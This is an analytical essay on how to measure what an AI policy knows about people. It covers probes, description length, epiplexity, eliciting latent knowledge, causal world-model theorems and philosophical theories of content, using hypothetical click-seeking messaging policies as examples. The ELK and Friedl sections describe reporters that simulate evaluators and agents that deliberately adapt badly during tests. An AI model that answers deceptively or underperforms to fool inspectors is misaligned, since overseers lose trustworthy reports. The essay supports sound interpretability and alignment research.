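Researchers who study neural networks call this kind of outside predictor a probe. They keep the network fixed, record its internal states on many inputs, and train a small model to predict some property from those states. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a successful probe shows that the network represents the property or only that the probe has learned the task. They point out that if the internal states preserve all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them.

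They tested this on ELMo, a language model, using probes that predicted whether each word was a noun, a verb or another part of speech. They also designed a control task that gives each distinct word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can do well on this task only by identifying words and memorising their labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

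A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, and the difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task but 92.8% on the control, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task.

Control tasks therefore expose probes that could succeed by memorising, but they don't rule out that a probe has learned a simple rule. An inspector could assign a random preference to each age and find that the probe struggles to memorise these preferences. The same probe might still learn for itself that younger people prefer urgency, because that rule is much easier to learn than a list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that high selectivity indicates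 that the representation genuinely encodes the property. This may be true of the copied age, but it doesn't follow that the policy learned anything about people. In Hewitt and Liang's tests, a linear probe had a selectivity of 20.6 points on a version of ELMo with trained word representations but untrained layers above them.

A better check for the exploitative policy is to compare its internal state with the raw profiles. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional form of V-information, which measures how much one variable helps the chosen predictors when they already have another. If a linear probe predicts preferences better from the profiles and the internal state together than from the profiles alone, the policy has done some processing that the linear probe couldn't. A predictor with unlimited computing power would gain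 nothing from the internal state if the policy computes that state from the profiles, because the predictor could repeat the computation.

Researchers also disagree about how to build control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random labels don't resemble language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so a probe does best by memorising each word's label. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that worked by prompting a language model reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. Judged by this gap, it would be the least selective probe, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

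A control can also target a particular shortcut, provided the inspector has thought of it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover an answer when copied into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by identifying each state's position. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels among states from the same position and trained control probes on the result. All 50 real probes in the main analysis did better than their controls. For the exploitative policy, the equivalent control would shuffle preferences among people with identical profiles. A probe that beats this control must be using something beyond the profile, such as a person's past clicks.

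### Charging for the probe

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, take the probe's complexity into account instead. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have a network's internal states, but only Alice has the correct labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. A good probe compresses the labels, but Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the message also has to account for it.

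One way to do this is to send the probe's weights, spending fewer bits on those that don't need to be precise. Another is the online code. Alice sends a small first block of labels without using a probe. She and Bob both train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to compress the next one. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process. If there are K possible labels and the first block contains t₁ of them, the total length is

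L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block | its internal states, probe trained on earlier blocks).

The total is small if the probe predicts well after only a few examples.

Voita and Titov tested description length on ELMo's lowest layer, where accuracy, the usual measure, was misleading. The probe was more accurate on the random control labels (96.3%) than on the real parts of speech (93.7%). But counting the probe's weights, the real labels took 163 kilobits to send and the control labels took 267. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the control labels in eight, but description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

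For the trained exploiter, we can use this approach to measure what the outsider contributes. Suppose Alice and Bob have the stored bits from 100 runs of the search, in equal numbers of worlds of each kind, and W is right in 95 of them. Without W, sending all the values of T takes 100 bits. With W, the total falls to about 33 bits if the probe starts with no information about W's reliability and updates its estimate after each value (by Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure). It would be about 29 bits if Bob knew from the start that W is right 95% of the time. Learning how to interpret W therefore adds about four bits, but using W still saves about 67 bits overall.

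The description length for the recorder's log depends on the probe. If the probe can already count clicks, it has almost as little to learn as with W. If it has to discover from 100 labelled logs that it should count them, the description is much longer. The locked log doesn't shorten the description at all. Measuring description length reveals the outsider's contribution, but somebody still has to decide which abilities the probe starts with, since those aren't counted.

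It doesn't solve the problem of the copied age either, because a rule linking age to preference is easy to learn. The inspector still needs a baseline without the policy's own learning. Voita and Titov create one by replacing ELMo's upper layers with random ones. In one set of tests, a probe identified parts of speech with 95.7% accuracy from the first random layer, close to the 97.8% it reached from the trained layer. But encoding the labels with the online code took 294 kilobits with the random layer and 192 with the trained one.

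### Short programs that take too long

In reply to Flint, Chloe Thompson proposed K(x) − K(x|r), and she also tried to measure how usable information is. She distinguished two obstacles to using it. One is physical, such as a map being locked in a safe. She didn't want this to affect the measure, since a map at the bottom of the sea still seems to contain knowledge. The other is the work needed to extract an answer, such as when someone has raw sensor readings from a go-kart instead of a map of the course. She hoped the length of the shortest program that recovers x from r would capture this work.

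Conditional complexity doesn't capture usability because it ignores running time. A short program can recover the readable log from the locked one by trying every possible log until one encrypts to the same file. Conditional complexity therefore treats the locked log as nearly as informative as the readable one, even though the search would never finish in practice. For this reason, Thompson withdrew the claim that her measure captured usability.

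Chris_Leong, whose comments prompted her proposal, thought we can say what a collection of particles represents only within some framework for interpreting it. We could then look for the simplest framework or decoder that works. Flint replied that a random string and a string describing the fundamental laws of physics would both have high Kolmogorov complexity. He wanted to know what gives the second string its power over the world.

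### Structure and randomness for a bounded observer

Finzi and colleagues separate random content from structure by limiting the observer's computing time. For data X and a time limit t, they consider programs P that assign probabilities to the data within that limit. The best program, P*, minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the other term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, their measure of structure. The remaining term, for P*, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random.

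They proved that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity for any observer limited to polynomial time. They also trained language models to predict the results of three simple rules, each applied 48 times to a row of 64 cells. The models soon predicted one rule's results perfectly, made no progress on another's, and kept improving on the third's as they found more structure. The three rules are equally simple to write down, so program length couldn't explain the difference.

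This answers part of Flint's question, because a random string has almost no epiplexity. But a statement of the laws of physics may be too short to have much epiplexity either, and it is useful because of what somebody can compute with it. Finzi and colleagues give the related example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The rules and the learning algorithm are easy to describe, yet the trained network contains megabytes of information that a limited observer couldn't quickly derive from them. A policy trained entirely on simulated people could similarly contain usable knowledge that is hard to get from the simulator's code.

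For the wording example, we can use the measure's conditional form, in which the program predicts T from a system's state. For a single world, the instructions for reading W would probably take up more than the 0.71 bits they save, so the best program would not use W. Over many runs of the search, the same short instructions save more bits than they take up. The entropy of T is then 0.29 bits per run for both A and E, as it was under V-information. B still provides very little information about T, and D provides none to a bounded observer.

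Counting program length also helps with the shared key. Even a short private key takes about 256 bits to write down, and unlocking each log saves at most 0.81 bits, so including the key would save bits overall only if there were more than 300 logs. With enough logs, the formal definition would again allow a program that nobody could find. The practical estimates avoid this problem because they also count the time needed to train the predictor.

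Conditional epiplexity is higher for the recorder than for A, because a program that counts clicks is longer than one that reads a single bit. The extra length comes from the counting that the outsider's predictor has to do, so it doesn't mean that the recorder knows more. Epiplexity therefore changes the comparison between the five systems little, but it helps explain why the log's size is misleading. About 27 of the log's 28 bits record chance events, which a bounded observer would classify as random content.

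Epiplexity may be more useful for large policies, where structure amounts to much more than a few bits. Finzi and colleagues estimate it roughly from the area between a network's training loss and its final loss, which shows how much the network gained by learning. But a policy trained only on clicks has no record of how well it predicted people's responses. Their more rigorous method trains a student network on a teacher's outputs and adds up the differences between their probabilities at each step. An inspector could try this with a policy as the teacher, since a policy's choice of message can be treated as a probability distribution. The result would measure how much structure the policy's behaviour has, but not what that structure concerns, so a policy with elaborate punctuation habits could score as highly as one with a detailed model of its readers.

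## Knowledge as a world model that could be reported

The easiest way to find out what a system knows about people would be to ask it, if an inspector could trust its answers. Flint looked for other methods because the system might answer deceptively. Research on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) tries to train systems to report honestly what they know, including facts that the people asking can't check. This research also suggests another definition of knowledge, in which a system knows a fact about people if it contains a world model and an honest report of that model would include the fact. A world model is an internal structure from which one can compute the consequences of events or actions.

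### A predictor and a reporter

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a hypothetical model that developers have trained to predict what cameras will show. Some catastrophic futures look good on camera, for example because somebody has tampered with the camera. To predict the images accurately, the model may have to keep track of the tampering, even though the images don't reveal it. The developers therefore add a reporter, a second network that reads the model's internal state and answers questions about what is happening.

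People can train the reporter only on questions whose answers they can check, and two different reporters would do equally well on those. The translator reports what is in the predictor's state, including any tampering. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the images would conclude and gives that as its answer. The two agree as long as a person would reach the right conclusion. If somebody tampers with the camera in a way no viewer could notice, the translator reports it and the human simulator answers that everything is fine. ARC described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

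Christiano and colleagues use "knows" informally, putting it in quotation marks and explaining it with the example of the predictor that "knows" about the tampering. This is good enough when a fact plainly affects what a system predicts, but it gives less guidance about a system that makes no predictions.

Christiano has also used the example of a model that represents Alice's thoughts only to predict her words. Training compares the model's predictions with what Alice says, but never compares its representation of her thoughts with the thoughts themselves. If we ask the model what Alice is thinking, it could translate that representation or predict what she would say if asked. The two answers differ whenever Alice is hiding something.

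The trained exploiter (A) is even further from having a reportable model, since it might get Alice to click without representing her thoughts or predicting her words. We could still attach a reporter to its memory and train it to answer "urgent" or "flattering" when asked which wording works, and it would be right 95% of the time. But a predictor's state leads it to expect some images and not others, so the state has a meaning that a reporter can get right or wrong. W only determines which message A sends and doesn't lead A to expect anything. The reporter's training adds the interpretation that people prefer this wording. If we asked how many people would click, or what they would do if nobody wrote to them, A would contain nothing for the reporter to translate.

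Training A further to predict clicks would give the reporter a predictor to read, but some of the knowledge might come from the extra training, as with probes. The forecaster (E) is closer to what ELK requires because its output is a statement about people, but that output is a single bit, which is a very small part of a world model.

### Beliefs as a causal model

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, replace the informal "knows" with a causal model of the agent's beliefs. They describe the environment by a causal influence diagram, a network with arrows from causes to effects, in which some nodes stand for the agent's decisions and for its utility, the quantity it gets rewarded for. One diagram describes the environment as it is, and another describes it as the agent believes it to be. Their main definitions are as follows:

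- A variable is latent for somebody who can't observe it directly.
- An agent is a map that returns a policy for every distributional shift, meaning every change in how the environment's variables behave. It is robustly capable if each of those policies is the best possible.
- An answer is truthful if it gives the variable's actual value.
- An answer is honest if it gives the value that is most probable according to the agent's own diagram and observations.

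A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes make an honest call that isn't truthful. So will a referee who wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes, even if they are always right. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest answers are the same as truthful ones for a capable enough agent whose observations determine the answer. The result wouldn't cover the forecaster, because its observations leave a 5% chance of error. It could honestly report W and still be wrong.

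The impossibility theorem concerns training by feedback. An evaluator, which could be a human or an automatic check, rewards each answer that matches its own best guess. The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The evaluator makes no mistakes on the situations used in training.
2. It does make mistakes in some other situation.
3. The training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training, so that, for all the developers know, it may produce any of them.

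Under these assumptions, the strategy may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares the goal of giving the most probable true answer with the goal of matching the evaluator. In training, the same answers are best for both goals, so an agent that only tries to match the evaluator gets a perfect score, and the strategy does not reject it. When the evaluator is mistaken, that agent repeats the mistake.

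For example, suppose a marketing team trains a system to read the results of message trials and state which wording works. The team grades the answers by a rule of thumb that young people respond to urgency and older people to flattery, and the rule happens to hold in every training population. A system that reads the trial results and one that applies the team's rule would get the same grades. They would disagree only in a new population where older people prefer urgency. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the team had made predictable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent would be dishonest, because imitating the mistakes earns more reward than reporting the truth.

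The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a guarantee, but doesn't estimate how often training would produce a dishonest agent, and ordinary training may well favour honest agents over dishonest ones, or the reverse. It also doesn't apply to methods that examine the inside of a network and use what they find to favour one capable agent over another. Friedl and colleagues suggest that interpretability methods could provide such feedback. However, they make the problem easier by assuming that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables. This sets aside the mapping between two models, which ARC considered the core difficulty. They also assume that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes.

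None of this shows whether the trained exploiter is honest, because the framework treats honesty as a property of answers to questions, and A does not answer questions. The framework also does not establish what A believes. Friedl and colleagues connect capability to beliefs through an earlier theorem by two of the paper's co-authors, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, but that theorem requires an agent to adapt to changes, and A sends W whatever happens.

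### Recovering a model from how a policy adapts

The earlier theorem shows that some policies must contain a causal model, even if nobody designed them to. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that is told how its environment has changed and must respond well without retraining. Its example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had a certain treatment. The doctor can't try random decisions to see who recovers, and to assess the patients' risks correctly, must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

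*Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* explains the intuition by working backwards from the utility. An agent that gets good results despite disturbances must have learned how the immediate causes of its utility affect that utility, then how the causes of those causes work, and so on.

The theorem covers a single decision with a single utility function, in an environment where the best decision depends on how the variables are distributed. The agent's regret is how far its average utility falls short of the best possible. If the regret is zero for every shift in a large set, the agent's policies determine the causal diagram and the probabilities for everything upstream of the utility. These shifts include forcing any variable to a value, transforming it by a fixed rule, and choosing at random between such changes. If the regret is small, the policies determine an approximate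 model. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may omit weak causal links. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments; the exceptions are a few finely balanced ones containing variables that never affect the best decision.

To extract the model, an observer mixes two changes and finds the point at which the agent switches decisions. We can do this with a more flexible sender than A, one that accepts news about the people it writes to. Suppose it gives urgency a 95% chance of being the more effective wording. We tell it that with probability q nothing has changed, and that otherwise a new population, which certainly prefers flattery, has replaced the old one. Urgency is now the better choice with probability 0.95q. The sender should switch wordings when

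0.95q = 0.5, so q = 0.526.

An observer who didn't know the 95% figure could vary q, see the switch at 0.526, and calculate 0.5/0.526 = 0.95. Richens and Everitt used this kind of procedure on simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments and showed it could recover causal relations between variables that the observer never saw.

The same procedure gets nothing from A, because A has no input for the news and sends the same wording at every value of q. If W is "urgent" and the new population prefers flattery, A gets 10% of people to click when it could get 30%. A therefore fails the theorem's condition by the largest margin the example allows, so its success in its original setting gives no reason to think it has a causal model. The failure doesn't prove that A lacks one, because the theorem only establishes what successful adaptation requires.

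In the transplant test, worse performance after a change is evidence of knowledge, whereas here good performance is the evidence. The two are consistent because the transplanted policy is not told about the change. This agent is told, so it can do well if it also knows what follows from the change.

Richens and Everitt assume that the decision doesn't affect any other variable that affects the utility. Our calculation satisfies this because sending a message doesn't change which wording people prefer, and we can treat the chance of a click as the utility. The assumption fails once we include people's thoughts, since an urgent message gets clicks by changing what people believe or feel. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to tasks where the agent's actions change its environment, including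 some where the agent observes only part of it. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car whose movements change how other drivers behave. Influencing people is also a task of this kind, so anyone inspecting exploitative policies needs the extended result.

The observer must also know what the agent is trying to achieve. If the sender secretly preferred flattering messages for some other reason, it would switch at a different point and the calculation would give the wrong probability. Friedl and colleagues raise the same concern about agents that pursue one goal in training and another elsewhere. A deceptive sender could also deliberately adapt badly during testing.

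### Many goals, or only the next click

A later theorem varies the agent's goal instead of its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that can pursue many different goals in one environment. The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and the probabilities of moving between them stay fixed. The agent can see which state it is in. A world model here is an approximation of those probabilities for each action.

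A goal can require several steps in order, and its depth n is the number of steps. The agent has a failure rate δ if its chance of achieving each goal up to that depth is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that its policy then determines every transition probability P to within

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition with a probability of 30% and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 7 percentage points at a depth of 101 and 2 points at a depth of 1,001. Even an agent that often fails must have learned an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals, though it may still know very little about rare transitions.

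The extraction method again looks for the point where the agent's choice switches. Suppose a sender that accepts goals must commit, with its first action, to one of two goals for its next 100 urgent messages: either at most r of them get clicks, or more than r do. When r is small, "more than r" is the better bet. If the true click rate is 30%, "at most r" becomes the better bet when r reaches 30. An observer can learn the click rate from the value of r at which the sender switches, without looking inside the sender or asking it for a forecast.

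Richens and colleagues tried a version of this on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover it. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agent learned to achieve longer goals. This is encouraging for inspectors, though the environment was small and contained no people.

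A is not a general agent in this sense. Its only goal is a click on the next message, and Richens and colleagues prove a separate theorem about agents that optimise only immediate outcomes. Even if a policy is optimal for every such goal, knowing the policy does not narrow the range of any single transition probability from zero to one, because the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work.

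This is a very good description of what A has learned. W indicates which of two click rates is higher, but A would send the same messages if the rates were 90% and 80%, or 2% and 1%. Knowing that one rate is higher than another is information about people, but it doesn't limit either rate taken alone, so the theorem is consistent with the earlier result that A holds 0.71 bits about people's preference. A therefore has information about people but no world model of them, at least as Richens and colleagues define one.

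A recommender system that maximises how long people stay subscribed looks further ahead than A, but the theorem about general agents doesn't automatically cover it either. The proof requires good performance on a whole family of goals, one for each value of r, and a policy trained on a single reward may be useless for all the others. The theorem also has limited relevance to minds, because it assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its environment, and people's fears, beliefs and habits are mostly hidden from the systems that influence them. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables.

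Richens and colleagues also decline to draw conclusions about what an agent "knows" in a deeper sense. They prove that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The model they recover is a model of the true environment. If we instead assume that the agent acts almost optimally given its own beliefs about the environment, the same method recovers the model it acts on, which may be false. This second model would be more interesting for an exploitative policy that rests on mistaken views about people.

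### Two psychologies with the same click rates

A sender could know both click rates exactly and still know nothing about why people click. In half of the worlds where people prefer the urgent wording, "Reply today or lose your place", they click because they fear losing the place. In the other half, they click because they habitually obey any deadline, even one they know has no consequences. In both halves, everyone clicks 30% of urgent messages and 10% of flattering ones, as before.

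Suppose a newspaper reveals that the deadline is false and that nobody will lose a place. The people who feared a loss then have little reason to click, while the people who obey deadlines keep clicking.

| Why urgency works | Urgent, before the news | Flattering, before the news | Urgent, after the news | Flattering, after the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of loss | 30% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Obedience to deadlines | 30% | 10% | 30% | 10% |

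(The figures after the news are assumptions, chosen so that the best wording depends on the reason.)

A carries no information about which psychology is true. Clicks before the news have the same probabilities under either psychology, so the trial results have zero mutual information with the reason. By the data-processing inequality, the same is true of anything computed from them. This applies to both W and the recorder's full log. More trials of the same two messages wouldn't help. Unlimited computing power could open the locked log, but it wouldn't help here either.

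The sender that pursues many goals may be just as ignorant, because the two click rates it has to know are the same under both psychologies. Richens and colleagues make a similar point with two variables that change together. An agent can achieve every goal without knowing which of the two causes the other, because both causal structures can produce the same transition probabilities. They conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

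After the news, knowing the reason helps a sender get more clicks. A sender that doesn't know it does best by continuing with urgency, which gets clicks from 5% of people in half the worlds and 30% in the other half, an average of 17.5%. A sender that knows the reason averages 20% by switching to flattery where people feared a loss and keeping urgency where they obey deadlines. If a sender chooses correctly in 95% of the worlds of each kind, it must have at least 0.71 bits of information about the reason, by the same argument that applied to A and people's preference.

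As before, the calculation has to use only one message, the first after the news, because the reactive exploiter (B) would eventually settle into sending flattery 51% of the time in the fearful worlds just by reacting to new clicks. The test also has to cover both kinds of world, because a policy that switched wordings after any bad news would make the right choice among fearful people without understanding them.

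### When to ascribe a model of people

A very simple policy could also give a correct first response in both kinds of world. Suppose the search runs some of its trials with people who have already read the newspaper. It could then store two bits, one for the best wording before the news and one for the best wording afterwards. This policy would hold information about why people click, since the second bit depends on the reason. But it would have acquired that bit in the same way as W, by trying both wordings and keeping the better one. Two bits stored this way seem too little to count as a model of human motivation.

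Another policy, by contrast, never had any trials after such news. During training, it sent some messages that gave a date but threatened no loss ("Please reply by Friday"). Obedient people often clicked these, and fearful people rarely did. When the news comes out, the policy immediately uses those results to choose the right wording. It has correctly applied what it learned in one situation to another, where the search had never scored it. The simplest explanation is that some part of the policy tracks why people respond, or holds a general rule that connects the two situations and has the same effect.

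The theorem by Richens and Everitt doesn't separate these two policies, because it concerns only what the responses determine. A table that listed the best decision for every possible shift would contain a causal model in their sense, even if it did no reasoning. In practice, such tables soon become impossible to build, because even forty yes-or-no facts about a recipient's situation can combine in about a trillion ways, far too many for a search to try each one on real people. A policy that responds well to combinations the search never tried must be generalising from others, and the more varied the changes it can handle, the harder it is to handle them without a causal model.

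A high click rate alone therefore doesn't justify ascribing a model of people to the policy, because somebody who knew only which wording works could achieve the maximum of 30%. It would be justified if the policy adapted correctly on the first attempt to several kinds of change absent from its training, in populations where the right response differs. The evidence would be stronger if the policy could also serve new goals, such as getting people to ignore a message, because then the knowledge wouldn't be tied to the reward that produced it.

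No sharp line marks when adaptation becomes good enough. The theorems describe ideal agents that adapt to every change in a large set, while real policies will adapt to only some of them. A sender that responds correctly to false deadlines but not to changes in price probably has a model of one small part of human behaviour, which seems a better description than saying that it understands people or that it only reacts.

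ELK becomes relevant again for a policy that does adapt, because a reporter would have something to translate. Developers who always attribute the success of urgent messages to fear of loss might train the reporter to give the same explanation, even where the policy's behaviour depends on people's obedience. But they could check the report against what the policy does. If the reporter outputs "fear of loss" and the policy keeps sending urgent messages after everyone has learned they have nothing to lose, the developers have a reason to doubt either the report or the policy's competence.

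## Whether skill at influencing people is knowledge about people

People who agree that the trained exploiter (A) holds 0.71 bits about people's preference could still disagree about whether it knows anything about people. A skeptic might say that those bits are about the click records, which happen to vary with the preference. Or the skeptic might grant that A is good at getting clicks but deny that being good at something amounts to knowing any fact.

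### What the stored wording is about

People's preference, T, is only one of the things the stored wording, W, varies with. The search computed W from the trial log, so anyone with the log and the order of the messages can work out W exactly, and W holds a full bit of information about the log. If a rival company runs its own search on the same people, with separate trials, the two stored wordings agree with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so W also holds about 0.55 bits about the rival's policy. Mutual information ranks these relationships but doesn't determine which of them makes W *about* something. If we chose the one with the most mutual information, W would be about the log, but the concern isn't that a machine knows about its own log.

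Neuroscientists have the same difficulty. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Baker and colleagues point out that such a cell could represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects or a small piece of texture, and that it plausibly represents all three if representing something only requires carrying information about it.

The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to get from amounts of information to its content in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). Communication theory deals in averages, but as Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, observes, there is no meaningful average of the news that his grandmother has had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married. He therefore defines content for a single signal. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

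P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is some petrol left if, given the reading, there certainly is some.

Dretske requires certainty partly because information should survive copying. Suppose we lowered the required probability to 0.94. W is right with probability 0.95, so it would carry the information that people prefer the urgent wording. If somebody copies W over a faulty line that is also right 95% of the time, the copy carries information about W. But the copy matches people's preference with a probability of only 0.905, so it doesn't carry the information about people's preference, even though each step met the requirement.

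Under the strict definition, W carries the information, for somebody who knows how the search works, that the urgent wording led in the trials, or tied and went out first. It does not carry the information that people prefer urgency, and longer trials would not change this, because the chance of a misleading run never reaches zero. Dretske does allow us to ignore some possibilities, such as the spring in a voltmeter suddenly behaving like silly putty, since nothing could carry information if we had to consider every logical possibility. But bad luck in sampling seems closer to his example of a fair lottery, in which nobody can know that their ticket will lose, however many tickets there are. On this reading, A has information about its training, but neither A nor the forecaster (E) has information about people.

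That is too strict for an inspector's purposes, because A gains nine of the ten available points. But Dretske also gives a reason to rank W above the log it came from, which mutual information does not. He thinks recognising something requires discarding information. Someone who glances around a crowded room may see all 28 people in it without coming to believe that there are 28, and a computer that only passed along whatever it received would not recognise anything. The recorder (C) keeps the whole log, whereas the search discarded nearly all of it and kept only which wording led. Dretske considers that kind of loss essential to forming a concept.

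### When the stored wording is wrong

In 5% of worlds, A sends everybody the less effective wording. Dretske's definition of information rules out the natural description of these cases, that A is mistaken about people, because under it a signal can carry only true information. He compares false information to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) illustrates the problem with Joan, who sees a small fox and thinks it is a cat. If a thought is about whatever causes it, hers is about cats or small foxes, so she has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and W has it too. The search stores "urgent" either because people prefer urgency or because chance results made it look as if they did. If W means that one or the other happened, it is never wrong, but it also no longer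 means anything about people, only that the urgent wording led in the trials.

The usual fix is teleosemantics, which bases content on what selection favoured. In Dretske's later version, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. A state can be wrong because it keeps this function even when it fails to perform it, just as a damaged heart still has the function of pumping blood.

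Selection may not settle what the function is, which PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* describes as the main objection to such theories. Dretske's example is a kind of marine bacterium that oxygen would kill. Tiny magnets inside it align with the Earth's field and so steer it down into oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet held nearby can make it swim up into oxygen and die. Whether anything in the bacterium has then misrepresented the world depends on whether the magnets are supposed to indicate oxygen-free sediment or just magnetic north. For W, the trial log corresponds to magnetic north. A search misled by chance results has still done its job perfectly if W's function is to indicate which wording led in the log, but it has failed if W's function is to indicate what people prefer.

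Dretske responded by requiring that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same distant feature, so that no fixed list of nearby signals covers everything it responds to. A fails this requirement because the search used only click counts and the finished policy can't learn. A sender that could also learn people's preference from their replies, complaints and purchases would more plausibly represent the preference itself. Philosophers dispute, however, whether Dretske's requirement solves the problem.

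Ruth Millikan's version of the theory makes a stronger case that A represents something about people. She thinks of a representation as a message from a producer to a consumer. Its content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to do its job in the way that got the consumer selected. When a frog sees a small dark object, for example, a signal from its visual system triggers its tongue. The tongue mechanism's job is to feed the frog, which takes food and not just light on the retina, so the signal means that frog food is present. In A, the search produces W and the sending machinery consumes it. The messages work only if the people who receive them respond to this wording. Old click records can't make anyone click, so W is about the people and not the records, and it is false in 5% of worlds.

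This is the best argument that A represents a fact about people, but it also shows how little that fact includes. The frog's signal means "food" without specifying whether the food is a fly, and W means something like "this wording works on them" without specifying why.

Paul Pietroski objected to Millikan's theory with a story about imaginary animals called the kimu. They are colour-blind until a mutation makes some of them respond to red and enjoy it. These kimu climb the nearest hill each morning to see something red, which keeps them away from the predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection favours the mutation only because of the predators. On Millikan's theory, the state that red triggers therefore means that no predators are nearby, even though the kimu respond only to the colour.

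Something similar could easily happen with messages. Suppose urgent messages work best after ten at night because readers are tired by then, and a search over policies keeps one that checks the clock. Millikan's theory seems to imply that the policy represents the reader as tired, while Pietroski would presumably say that it represents the time. If a company had promised not to model its users' state of mind, using this policy would seem to break the promise on Millikan's account but not on Pietroski's.

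Teleosemantics also makes content depend on the past, and Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, says this is why it is controversial. Two identical files containing "urgent" would differ in meaning if a search produced one and a coin toss produced the other. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to find knowledge by examining a file. But a developer who kept training records could tell the two files apart without comparing other worlds.

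### Knowing how and knowing that

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. He argued that know-how can't always consist in knowing facts. People can consider a fact intelligently or stupidly, so if acting intelligently always required considering a fact first, considering that fact intelligently would require considering another, and so on without end. People can also tell jokes well without being able to state any rules of humour. Likewise, one might say that A knows how to get clicks without knowing anything about the people who click.

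However, Ryle also distinguished skills from habits. In a habit, each performance is a copy of the one before, while somebody with a skill keeps learning from what they do. A always sends the same wording, so by this standard it has a habit. The reactive exploiter (B) changes what it does after each result, but only by a fixed rule, and it never improves. The search that produced A fits Ryle's description of a skill better than either policy does.

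Demski's notion of tacit knowledge requires far less, since even a screw has tacit knowledge about fitting its hole. A has tacit knowledge of how to get clicks, but so does a policy hard-coded to send urgent messages, if those messages happen to work in its world. The notion alone therefore wouldn't help an inspector much.

Other philosophers, known as intellectualists, deny that know-how is a separate kind of knowledge. Jason Stanley, a prominent intellectualist, holds that knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing that a particular method is a way to ride a bicycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) treats the question as unsettled.

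If the intellectualists are right, A's know-how would be knowledge that sending a certain wording is a way to get people to click, which is a fact about people. The forecaster would have the same knowledge without the means to use it, like a retired ski jumper who still knows how to jump. But an intellectualist could also argue that A can't know any facts, and so doesn't know how to get clicks even though it gets them. We therefore still need to decide whether a system that asserts nothing can know a fact.

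### Five definitions of knowledge

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) sets know-how aside and adapts five philosophical definitions of knowing a fact to language models. Four of them require belief, meaning that the model gives the proposition high confidence compared with the alternatives.

| Definition | A system knows a proposition if | Could it apply to A? |
|---|---|---|
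| True belief | It is true, and the system believes it, believes everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it | No, since A takes no position on most of what follows |
| Justified true belief | It is true, the system believes it, and a rationale is available | Only if sending W counts as believing |
| Knowledge as basic | It is in the system's store of knowledge | Only if W counts as a proposition and not an instruction |
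| Intellectual virtue | It is true, and the system believes it purely because of an aim at truth | No, since the search aimed at clicks |
| Predictive accuracy | The system probably has true beliefs about it and about the relevant things that follow | Only if sending W counts as believing |

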